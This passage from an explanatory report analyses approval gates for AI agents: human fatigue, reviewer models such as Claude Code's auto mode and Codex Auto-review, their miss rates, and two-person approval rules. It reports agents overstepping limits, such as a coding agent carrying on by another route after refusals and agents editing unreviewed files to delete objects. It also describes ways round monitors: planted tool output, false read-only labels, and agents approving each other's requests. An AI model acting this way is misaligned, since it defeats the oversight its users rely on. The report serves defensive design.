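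| Share of those requests refused | 13.6% | 59.6% | 45.0% to 75.8%, depending on the display |

The studies differ in what counts as a wrong approval. Nobody wants a clearly dangerous command to run, but some people might be glad if an assistant phoned the airport to confirm a flight. Yan counted this call as unwanted, and 30 of the 34 people who decided every action approved it. Without that call, this group's refusal rate would be about 68%. The different definitions therefore make the gap between the two studies look smaller than it is.

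Three other differences could explain the gap. The dangerous command was rare, the testers had another job to do, and they had to work out the command's effect from a line of code. Psychology experiments support the first explanation, and Hossain and colleagues' comparison of displays supports the third. None of the three studies varied how rare the harmful requests were, so nobody can say how much each factor contributes. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing this next.

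The engineer with the volume agent is in much the same position as Anthropic's testers. She has her own work, and almost every request she sees is harmless. A clear display should help her, but the company shouldn't expect her to catch 60% or 76% of the bad deletions if they are scattered among hundreds of good ones.

### What practitioners report

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish. Another, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, expected to read nothing and just test the result.

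People say they are more careful with some requests than others. In the survey, 76.6% said they check more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. Almost all are more willing to grant read-only access, 69.2% are less willing to let an agent delete files, and 23.4% would never allow it. Interviewees also cared about whether they could undo the action, which supports putting recovery information in the request.

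These are self-reported habits, and the sample came from professional contacts and social media, so it may overrepresent people with strong opinions about agents. Most practitioners say they check requests like the dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment, yet 86% of the testers approved that command. People may intend to look harder at risky commands but fail to notice them.

Looking harder doesn't always help either. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing agents, reports that participants ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied greatly. In the volume agent example, the engineer could spend ten minutes checking a volume's size and attachments without learning that the payments team still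 needs it.

Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference, since the user may only have been tired or facing a deadline. A harness that learns from them could turn a bad habit into a permanent permission. Yan suggests that after repeated approvals, the system could propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm, such as allowing messages to one recipient. This is safer than learning silently, but a tired user may also confirm the rule without thinking, so the company should limit such suggestions to actions it can undo.

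Refusals can be ambiguous as well. One interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. He couldn't tell whether it still respected his wishes. If the engineer refuses a request to delete a volume, the harness should record whether she objects to that one call or to any deletion of the volume. If she objects to any deletion, the harness should block every tool that could remove the volume until the task ends.

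### A rule for spending attention

Asking about a call is worthwhile when:

p × d × L > t

Here p is the probability that the call is harmful, d is the probability that the person refuses a harmful call, L is the loss if a harmful call runs, and t is the loss from asking, which includes the person's time and the harmless calls she refuses by mistake.

Suppose one staging deletion in 100 is a mistake that would take up 20 hours of a colleague's time, and the engineer catches half of these mistakes. Each request then saves six minutes on average, far more than the 33 seconds she takes to answer it. If she is so tired that she catches only 5%, the saving falls to 36 seconds, and the request is hardly worth making. If the company can reverse the deletion in ten minutes, each request saves only three seconds even when she is alert.

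The formula treats each request separately, but d depends on how many others the engineer has to answer. An unnecessary request wastes her time and also makes her less likely to catch the next dangerous one. This leads to three rules:

- **Deny what the task never needs.** The volume agent never has to delete a snapshot or a production volume, so no person should have to consider it.
- **Automate what the company can undo,** provided that somebody will notice a mistake in time. For some reversible actions, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel.
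- **Ask about the plan and the few irreversible calls.** These are the decisions where a person's knowledge can prevent a loss that nobody can repair later.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends a similar order for each call: apply deny rules first, then allow rules, and send whatever remains to a person. Deny rules come first so that a broad allow rule can't override a ban. Anthropic has made automated review the default but still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

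Approving a plan instead of every step lets the user change the whole approach while that is still easy. But a plan can't cover everything, and an early mistake can spoil all the later steps. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models where to place confirmations within a task. Salerno and colleagues report that the study's 48 participants preferred confirming at intermediate points to checking only at the end. For the volume agent, the natural point to confirm is after it has chosen the volumes and before it marks any for deletion.

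The company also needs to limit the number of approval requests. Otherwise, an attacker who can influence the agent could bury one harmful action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, with a reviewer capacity of 25, this attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions if the harness requested approval for 88% of routine actions. If it requested approval for 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions. Once the engineer reaches her limit, the harness should hold further calls until the next day or pass them to a colleague. It shouldn't approve them automatically, because that would let the harmful action through.

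### Counting the requests

Suppose staging has 240 volumes and the agent selects 100 for deletion. The agent lists the volumes once, looks up each one, and creates 30 missing snapshots. It also tries to delete four old snapshots, which the company's inventory forbids. The delayed process described earlier first makes a volume unavailable, then gives its owner 14 days to cancel the deletion.

The tool server finds eight volumes that need individual attention. Three belong to the payments team, and the engineer asked the agent to keep any data that team still needs. The owners of the other five have left the company or will be away until after the snapshots expire. Nobody is likely to notice a mistake with these five in time to use the software's undo, so deleting them is irreversible in practice.

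| Calls | Number | Requests if the harness asks about every call | Requests if it asks about every volume | Requests under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List and look up volumes | 241 | 241 | 0 | 0 |
| Create snapshots | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete snapshots | 4 | 4 | 0, denied | 0, denied |
| Delete ordinary volumes | 92 | 92 | 92 | 1, for the plan |
| Delete the eight exceptions | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
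| **Total** | **375** | **375** | **100** | **9** |

At 33 seconds each, 375 requests would take almost three and a half hours. The eight individual requests take less than five minutes, which leaves the engineer time to read the plan properly.

Her approval has to cover a fixed list of 92 volumes and their version numbers. If a colleague changes a volume before the agent reaches it, the harness drops it from the list and requests her approval for it separately. The plan should group the volumes by owner and show when each last changed, because one wrong volume among 92 is a rare target. She may still miss it, but the owner then has 14 days to object.

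The company can also measure how well she is paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Airports already do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. The harness could occasionally show the engineer a request she should refuse, make sure approving it does nothing, and tell her afterwards that it was a test.

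Such tests may improve detection as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched 250 displays for a letter T that appeared in only 10% of them. The students found more of these rare targets when the researchers added 50 displays with known targets and feedback. Earlier experiments had found that making people wait before they answer doesn't eliminate the low-prevalence effect, so a timer on the "Approve" button probably won't be enough.

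One test for every five real requests would be unbearable with 375 requests, but with nine requests it means only about two tests. The tests also have to resemble the mistakes the company fears. Becker and colleagues found that practice at finding one target did little to help with finding a different one. A planted request to delete a production volume would therefore do little to help the engineer notice a staging volume that the payments team still needs.

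## Using a model to review tool calls

The harness can send approval requests to a reviewer model instead of the engineer. The reviewer is a second model that allows or blocks the agent's tool calls. Fatigue doesn't affect it, and in the tester experiment Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands however long the session lasted. But the share of harmful calls a reviewer misses depends heavily on which calls it judges, and published figures for Anthropic's reviewer range from 5.7% to 81%.

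### How auto mode decides

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a model reviews tool calls when auto mode is on. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), new sessions start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. A project's settings file can't turn it on, so opening a stranger's code doesn't by itself hand approvals to a model.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the path of a call as of March 2026:

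1. The user's permission rules apply first. Auto mode sets aside any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python program, because the most dangerous commands would then skip the review.
2. Tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, run without review.
3. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, on the grounds that the user can inspect them through version control.
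4. Everything else goes to the reviewer model, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services. It answers "block" or "allow" in a single token, under an instruction to block when in doubt.
5. If the answer is "block", the model judges the same input again, this time reasoning step by step, and the second answer counts.

Most calls pass the quick filter, so the harness uses reasoning only on the rest. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls, and the second stage cut that to 0.4%. But the second stage can only release calls that the filter blocked, so it adds misses. On actions that went beyond what the user wanted, it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%, so more than half of the final misses were calls that the filter had stopped.

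The reviewing model sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's own text so that the agent can't argue for a bad call. It also removes the tools' output, which can contain planted instructions. When Anthropic tried including the agent's text and the tool output, the reviewer got worse at catching excessive actions. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest excessive actions but blocked some that users had plainly requested.

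Under a fixed template, the model must judge a command by what it will do, not how it looks, and treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised, so "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise a mass deletion. A company can edit three other parts of the prompt: the infrastructure it trusts, the actions to block and the exceptions. The default list has more than twenty block rules, including rules against destroying data, weakening security and bypassing review.

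Auto mode also reviews a task when one agent hands it to another, because the reviewer monitoring the second agent would treat the instruction as a user's message, so the task would look authorised.

By August 2026, Anthropic had added hard denials for actions such as sending secrets outside the company. The reviewer should never approve these actions, even if the user asks, so a user who wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Hard denials still depend on the model recognising that an action is forbidden. For a tool with a known name, such as `delete_snapshot`, an ordinary deny rule in the harness is therefore stronger.

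After a block, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer route without working around the refusal. Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, return the session to manual approval. If no user is present, the process ends instead. A limit is necessary because every retry gives a harmful call another chance to get through. If an agent rephrased a harmful call and each version had an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, since a reviewer that blocks one version will tend to block the others.

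### Auto-review and ActionGuard

OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs commands in a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses they can reach. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documents a reviewer that takes over when the agent asks to cross that boundary:

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Calls it reviews | All except reads, project edits and calls already covered by a rule | Calls that would leave the sandbox or that otherwise need approval |
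| What the model receives | The user's messages and the tool calls | Those, plus the agent's visible messages and relevant tool output |
| Repeated denials | Three in a row or 20 per session lead to manual approval | Three in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn |

Auto-review can use tool output to determine who owns a volume, and it can run read-only checks. This means planted text can reach the reviewer as well as the agent. An MCP tool's annotations can affect whether the reviewer examines it, so a false "read-only" label might let a deletion skip review. A user can override a denial for one retry of the exact call, but the reviewer also examines the retry and may deny it again.

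ActionGuard, the part of Magentic-UI that applies the "always", "maybe" and "never" labels, uses a model only to decide whether to ask the user about a "maybe" action. The user therefore still decides on the worst actions, but also still faces the interruptions that auto mode and Auto-review remove.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how rarely an agent has to interrupt its user when a model reviews its actions. Of 10,000 actions in OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. The agent then found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. The reviewer also denied 90.3% of invented cases of excessive action, but the post doesn't say how many there were.

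### The published error rates

Miss rates were much lower in Anthropic's own tests than in the first independent test. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, AmPermBench, and used it to test auto mode in spring 2026, with Sonnet 4.6 as the agent.

| Test of auto mode | Calls judged | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic employees' ordinary calls, March | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
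| Excessive actions from real sessions, March | 52 | 17% missed |
| Invented data leaks, March | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
| Dangerous commands in the tester experiment, August | 1,053 | 11% missed |
| AmPermBench, unsafe actions | 142 | 81.0% missed |
| AmPermBench, safe actions | 111 | 19.8% wrongly blocked |

The 17% is only about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In the tester experiment, the model blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people refused only six that the model had allowed. Neither the model nor the people stopped the remaining 110 of the missed commands.

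If 10 of an agent's 1,000 calls were harmful, auto mode would stop eight of them and block four harmless calls at Anthropic's March rates. At AmPermBench's rates, it would stop two harmful calls and block 196 harmless ones.

### Why AmPermBench found so many misses

The benchmark has 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Each request makes clear what the user wants but may leave the target vague, as in "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". The benchmark lists which objects the agent may change for each request. In this example, the agent may change `job-dev-4812-a` but not `job-dev-4812-s`, which belongs to someone else.

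Those lists make the test much harder than Anthropic's. Each of the 52 real actions in Anthropic's test had already looked wrong to someone, either an employee who refused it or a person who flagged it later. AmPermBench counts every change to an unlisted object as unsafe, even if the object's name differs from a listed one by a single letter. The reviewer can't see who owns a job because auto mode removes the tool output that would show it. It was somewhat better at stopping commands with many targets than commands aimed at a single wrong target, although the mix of tasks explains part of that difference.

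The lists also affect the false blocks. Under AmPermBench's rules, a hint that a job "could use attention" counts as permission to cancel it. Under Anthropic's template, the reviewer should not treat vague remarks as permission, so some blocks that the benchmark counts as errors may be intended. Repeated attempts at the same blocked command also count separately.

Mistakes in applying the rules affect the miss rate much less. Claude Opus labelled each action using the lists and the full conversation, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Reversing the six disputed labels would only lower the miss rate from 81.0% to 79.6%.

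Unreviewed file edits account for 51 of the 115 misses. When the agent couldn't find the expected command, it often edited the project file that recorded the jobs or stored objects, and auto mode doesn't review such edits. The reviewer missed 64 of the 91 actions that did reach it, or 70.3%. The edits therefore account for only about 11 of the 64 percentage points between Anthropic's 17% miss rate and the benchmark's 81%. The choice of tasks and the labelling rule must account for most of the rest.

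The simulation also partly explains the gap for file edits. A real cloud provider keeps its own record of volumes, so editing a local file can't by itself delete a volume. But if the company manages its volumes with Terraform, an unreviewed edit to the configuration can lead to a deletion at the next `apply`, so the harness still has to check the plan.

Ji and colleagues call their benchmark a stress test and don't claim that it contradicts Anthropic's figures. With auto mode on, the agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely, compared with 38 when every call ran unreviewed.

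### Later tests

Later studies support parts of this explanation without repeating the experiment. For *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, some of the same researchers (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 2,208 requests with approvals switched off. Among runs in which an agent acted, it did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% when the request named the exact target, but in only 8.6% when the reference was vaguest. The agents acted almost equally often whether a mistake would be contained or widespread. Vague targets like those in AmPermBench are thus a realistic source of errors, and users can prevent many of these errors by naming the exact target.

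*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also tested agents without a reviewer. Deleting the paragraph that stated what the user had authorised raised Claude Code's rate of excessive actions from 0.0% to 17.1% on otherwise identical tasks. A few sentences in the prompts can therefore change how many harmful calls reach a reviewer.

The reviewer also relies on the user's words. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much access agent defences leave open, found that auto mode allowed every call tested when the user's message contained the instruction for it. An engineer who types the wrong volume identifier therefore can't count on the reviewer to notice the mistake.

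*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tested auto mode, but with other companies' models as agent and reviewer, so its results can't confirm or refute the earlier rates. In each of its 102 dangerous tasks, a harmless-looking command runs a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites files. Each task has a counterpart with the same request and command but a harmless tool. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The command `make clean` may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, and the reviewer can't tell which from the command alone.

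Their own system, Caper, runs the command in an isolated container, records which files it changes and what it tries to contact, and gives a reviewer a short report. If the reviewer refuses, Caper restores the container. Replacing auto mode's reviewer with Caper, using the same models, reduced harm to 6.9%. In a separate comparison, the reviewer blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins without a report and 1.0% with one. Giving the reviewer better information helped far more than making it more suspicious. Like YoloFS, though, Caper can't undo the deletion of a cloud volume.

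### The comparison of real sessions

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that allow the use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

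These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the pipeline flags. Suppose there were 100,000 manual sessions and 100,000 auto mode sessions, and 60 of each contained serious harm. If the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,500 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.0% and 2.4%, even though auto mode had prevented no serious harm. Anthropic doesn't report the number of sessions in either group or how often the pipeline flags each kind.

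Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode wasn't yet the default. Anthropic had advised careful manual review for high-stakes infrastructure, and people who followed that advice would have put their riskiest work in the manual group. The gap appeared at every level of severity, which suggests that access to production doesn't fully explain it. Still, the comparison can't show how much of the gap auto mode caused. To measure that, Anthropic would have to randomly assign similar users to the two modes and count harm in all their sessions.

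### What the reviewer can't supply

A reviewer model can't guarantee that every unsafe action will be blocked. Trębacz and colleagues found cases in which people and automated tests misled Auto-review into approving commands, and they don't expect systems of this kind ever to give firm guarantees. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that auto mode missed and found that the model had usually identified the danger but treated weak evidence, such as an earlier approval of a similar action, as consent. Anthropic hasn't found a change to the prompt that fixes this without unacceptable drawbacks.

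The model also can't judge facts it doesn't receive. If the engineer says to keep whatever the payments team still needs, auto mode's reviewer sees her instruction and the identifier `stg-17c0be22`, which doesn't reveal the volume's owner. The harness can add the owner, the date of the last change and the state of the snapshots from the company's records. For code, Anthropic gives the reviewer the repository's current status before a command that could discard unsaved work. But the records may not show that a colleague plans to use the volume next week.

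A model can't take responsibility for a deletion either. If the engineer approves a bad deletion, the company can ask what she checked and change how she works, but the model's stated reason is only generated text, like the PocketOS agent's confession. Someone at the company has to be responsible for the model's review rules and the calls they let through. Anthropic itself still advises human review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

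For the volume agent, the reviewer is most useful before the engineer reads the plan. It can read the descriptions of the 92 ordinary volumes and find a note the rules don't cover, such as "keep for the audit". The harness should let the reviewer move a volume from the plan to an individual request, but never the reverse. Text planted in a description can then cause, at worst, an unnecessary request or a missed warning, and the engineer still has to approve the deletion.

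## Requiring two approvers

If the reviewer model raises no warning and the engineer misreads a request, nothing else stops the deletion. The company can tolerate this for most staging volumes, because the owner has 14 days to object, but it is more serious for the five volumes whose owners have left or are away. For those five, the company can use a two-person rule, under which an action runs only if two separate parties each approve it.

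The best-known two-person rule protects nuclear weapons. Wellerstein (2018) explains in *Two-man rule* that American missile silos required two keys, set too far apart for one person to turn both. Banks likewise split the combination of a vault between employees. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder applied the idea to computers as "separation of privilege" in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, and credited Roger Needham with pointing out its relevance two years earlier. If different people, organisations or programs hold the two keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson based their security model for business computing partly on separation of duty. In a purchasing department, for example, one employee orders goods, another records their arrival and a third authorises payment, so an employee would need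 an accomplice to pay for goods that never arrived.

### Forms in use

Programmers know the two-person rule from protected branches, which are versions of the code that nobody can change without meeting set conditions, usually another programmer's approval. On GitHub, the largest code-hosting service, authors can't approve their own changes, and a team can set approvals to lapse when the author adds new code. If a programmer asks GitHub's Copilot agent to write a change, that programmer's approval doesn't count towards the required number either.

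Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers multi-party approval for sensitive operations, such as accessing a backup vault. The customer names a team of approvers and sets how many must agree. When someone attempts a protected operation, AWS opens a time-limited session in which the approvers review the request independently.

An m-of-n quorum requires approval from any m people in a group of n. Software can count the approvals, or cryptography can enforce the quorum by splitting a key among the group. For a 2-of-n quorum, the key is the height at which a random straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets a different point on the line. Any two holders can combine their points to find the line and therefore the key, but a single point is compatible with every possible key. Real systems do this with whole numbers modulo a large prime. Whoever combines the points has the whole key and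 could use it again. A threshold signature is safer for deletions because it lets the holders jointly sign one request without ever assembling the key.

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act imposes a two-person rule on remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. An amending law has delayed the rule's start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rule doesn't cover an agent that deletes volumes, but its wording is a useful model because it requires two humans and separate verification.

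### A rule for the volume agent

For the five volumes, the company could adopt these terms:

1. Each approver signs in with a credential that neither the agent nor the other approver can use.
2. The engineer who gave the agent its task can't be one of the two approvers.
3. No agent that she controls can approve either, and neither can an agent that her agent has started.
4. Each approver sees the full request and answers without knowing the other's answer.
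5. Both approvals cover the same exact call, expire after 24 hours and work once.
6. One refusal ends the request.
7. In an emergency, a named person can act alone with a separate credential. This alerts the other approvers at once, and somebody reviews the action the next day.

Many payment systems use a lighter version, in which the requester counts as the first person and one colleague approves. That works when the requester has chosen the exact payment. The engineer only asked for "old staging volumes" to be deleted, and the agent picked the five, so her request doesn't count as a first approval for deleting those volumes. She can still screen the agent's requests so that her colleagues don't have to review the ones she rejects.

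An industry analysis cited in Jing's *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) warns that agents can get around the ban on approving their own requests by sending requests through each other. *L3M* (2026) describes a harness for agents that extend their own abilities. The harness limits this workaround by letting an agent grant authority to agents it has started but never to itself, and it reserves some approvals for people. In one pattern the paper suggests, one agent builds a program but can't run it, and another runs the program but can't change it.

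The program that holds the deletion credential has to enforce the terms. *ContextNest* (2026), a system for managing the documents that agents rely on, does this in its governed mode. Its API stops anyone from publishing a version they wrote, even if they have a reviewer's rights. Because the check is in the API rather than the interface, a faulty or altered interface can't skip it. But the check compares accounts, so if the engineer has two, or her agent has its own, a simple comparison would treat them as different people. The company therefore needs a record of which person is responsible for each account.

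The approvers also have to be able to spot a mistake. The US Air Force (2020) requires each member of a nuclear two-person team to know the task's safety requirements and be able to detect a wrong act promptly. It doesn't allow two people with only interim certification to form a team. For a volume whose owner has left, the company might choose the head of the owner's old team, who knows what the data was for, and a storage engineer, who knows whether the snapshots can be restored. Two storage engineers would also pass the software check, but they would probably overlook the same facts about the data.

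Air Force personnel must report a violation whenever a lone person had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, whether or not anyone did. The company can apply the same standard by searching for any single credential that could delete the five volumes and treating it as a fault even if nobody has used it that way. Two people should also have to approve changes to the rule. Otherwise, one administrator could remove the requirement for a second approval, delete a volume and restore the rule.

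The Air Force allows deviations when an emergency immediately threatens people or the weapon, and requires a report afterwards. Deleting an old staging volume is almost never urgent. Stopping the agent is usually the urgent action, and anyone should be able to do that alone.

Waiting for a second approval leaves more time for a call to change before it runs. Kodathala and colleagues found that software could alter what executes after approval in four of the eight agent runtimes where they could measure this. The log can also lose records if both approvals are written at once. In Jing's measurements of a shared log file, 9.66% of records disappeared without an error when two programs wrote at the same time, and 31.32% when eight did. The log should therefore accept one entry at a time, and the deletion program should refuse the call unless it finds both approvals.

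### Which pairs count as two

Kodathala and colleagues argue that an approval is a second factor only if someone who has compromised the agent still can't produce it. By that standard, the agent's own approval doesn't count. Even an uncompromised agent adds little as an approver. Jing told three commercial models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action and had them judge requests. They permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations (349 of 447 interpretable answers). One model treated the words "please execute this" alone as approval and permitted every dangerous operation.

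The more important test is which mistakes each pair can catch:

| Pair | The agent misreads the task | The user asks for the wrong thing | Two approvers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and its user | The user may notice | Neither is likely to notice | No |
| User and reviewer model | Either may notice | The model usually accepts the user's word | No |
| Two reviewer models | Either may notice, unless both have the same blind spot | Both usually accept the user's word | No |
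| User and a colleague | Either may notice | The colleague may notice | Only under the lighter version |
| Two colleagues of the user | Either may notice | Either may notice | Yes |

A user paired with a reviewer model comes closest to satisfying the two-approver rule without a second person. The two have separate credentials and different weaknesses, but the model is unlikely to catch the user's mistakes. The company can still use this pair for actions it can undo, but should label it "one approver with an automated check" so that nobody later mistakes it for approval by two people.

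### How often both miss

If two reviewers independently miss harmful calls with probabilities m₁ and m₂, both miss the same harmful call with probability m₁ × m₂. Two such reviewers who each miss 10% of harmful calls would both miss 1% of them.

Anthropic's experiment with paid testers allows a check on this assumption, because a person and a model judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands. Anthropic gives the totals and the cases in which only one of them objected, and the other two numbers follow by subtraction:

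| | Model blocked | Model allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

The person alone allowed 86.4% of the commands, and the model alone allowed 116, or 11.0%. If each command had needed both approvals, 110 would still have run, or 10.4%. If their misses had been independent, the figure would have been 86.4% × 11.0%, or 9.5%. Adding the model to the person would therefore have cut misses from 86.4% to 10.4%, while adding the person to the model would have cut them by 0.6 percentage points, instead of the 1.5 expected under independence.

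People refused 14.6% of the commands that the model blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If the testers answered independently, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 100 experiments. The most likely explanation is that some dangerous commands look harmless to anyone who reads only the text.

When misses have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both reviewers miss becomes:

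m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

In Anthropic's data ρ is only about 0.09, but even that correlation would raise the joint miss rate of two good reviewers who each miss 10% from 1% to 1.8%. A correlation of 0.39 would raise it to 4.5%. Independence matters most when both reviewers are good, because their joint miss rate would otherwise be so low. In Anthropic's experiment, the bigger problem was that people caught so little. Volunteers using the best display that Hossain and colleagues tested refused 75.8% of harmful requests. A person who did as well would bring the joint miss rate down to 2.7% if the misses were independent.

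These calculations also assume that a reviewer works equally hard when somebody else is checking. The testers didn't know that a model would judge the same commands, so they had no reason to rely on it. Suppose an engineer working alone misses 25% of bad deletions. If she and a colleague each miss 50% because they rely on each other, 25% still get past both, and the company has paid for a second approver without reducing its losses.

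### Refusals and delay

Two approvers also refuse more harmless calls, because either can say no. If they wrongly refuse shares f₁ and f₂ independently, the combined share is:

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)

Volunteers using the best display refused 14.2% of legitimate requests. If two such reviewers decided independently and either could block a request, they would refuse 26.4%, or less if they tended to refuse the same requests. Anthropic published no figures for false refusals in its tester experiment, so nobody can calculate the combined rate for the person and the model in that experiment.

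The delay depends on how many people are eligible to approve. Suppose each potential approver independently has a 60% chance of responding within an hour. If the rule names two people, both respond in time in 36% of cases. If any two of five people can approve, at least two respond in time in 91% of cases.

A quorum can lose this advantage because the least careful approvers can pass a harmful request. Suppose each of the five has a 30% chance of wrongly approving a certain bad deletion. Two named people would both approve it 9% of the time. If all five answer and any two approvals suffice, it passes 47% of the time, even when the other three have refused. Ending the request at the first refusal brings the figure back to 9%, because the first two people to answer must then both approve. The harness also has to detect when the agent resubmits a refused deletion as a new request. Kodathala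 and colleagues list another way round such rules, which is to split an action into parts that each stay below the approval threshold. The company should therefore count deletions over the whole task.

### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have used a similar rule for decades. Before giving certain drugs, a nurse must have a colleague check the patient, the drug and the dose. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence that two checks led to fewer errors than one. Of the three good-quality studies, one found a reduction, one found no reduction and the third measured only whether nurses followed the procedure.

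Double-checking has disappointed partly because the second check is often not independent. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), the largest direct study, Westbrook, Li and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses. In 92.5% of those cases, nurses did the check, but the first nurse told the second something that could influence the answer, such as the dose she had calculated. Only 36 doses (1.0%) got an independent check.

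For these doses, double-checking was not reliably linked to errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). Errors were less likely when nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it (0.71, 0.54 to 0.95). Nurses who volunteer for extra checks may be more careful anyway, so the checks may not explain the difference. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether independent checking works.

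A small simulation suggests that a second checker can help catch errors. In a randomised trial published in 2018, Douglass, Elder and colleagues planted two errors for nurses to find. Of the nurses checking alone, 9% detected a wrong dose, compared with 33% of those in pairs. For a wrong vial, the figures were 54% and 100%. The estimates are very uncertain because the trial had only 43 pairs of nurses, and people in a simulation may check more carefully than they do on a busy ward.

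For the volume agent, the hospital evidence supports hiding each approver's answer from the other. The harness can enforce this far more easily than a ward can, because it controls what each person sees. It can't stop the two from discussing the request elsewhere or make either of them open the details.

### Models that make the same mistakes

A company might try to get a second opinion cheaply by adding another reviewer model. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much such opinions are worth. Nine models from seven families judged, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. He calculated the number of independent votes to which the panel was equivalent:

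n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. By the same formula, two models with that correlation are equivalent to 1.44, and adding more models cannot raise the total above about 2.6. On the main set of 1,000 items, all nine models were wrong together on 51, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

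The panel's majority vote was about as accurate as its best member on the main set (72.0% against 71.8%) and less accurate on another (77.7% against 84.2%). Weak models can outvote a good one in a majority vote, but under a two-approver rule every reviewer must approve, so a second reviewer can't let through a call that the first one blocks. The rule also produces more false refusals. Correlated errors therefore reduce the benefit of adding a second model, but they don't make the gate weaker than the first model alone, as long as nobody relaxes another check because two models agreed.

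Using a different company's model as the second approver helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points to shared training data and model families as sources of this dependence between models.

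The 60% can't be used directly in the formula for joint misses. It measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both fail, but two reviewers that both fail to block a harmful call always give the same wrong answer, which is to allow it. Kohli's correlations are closer to the one in the formula, but they come from models judging sentences, and most of those models are now old. A company should estimate the correlation from its own cases by giving two reviewers the same set of harmful calls and counting how many both allow.

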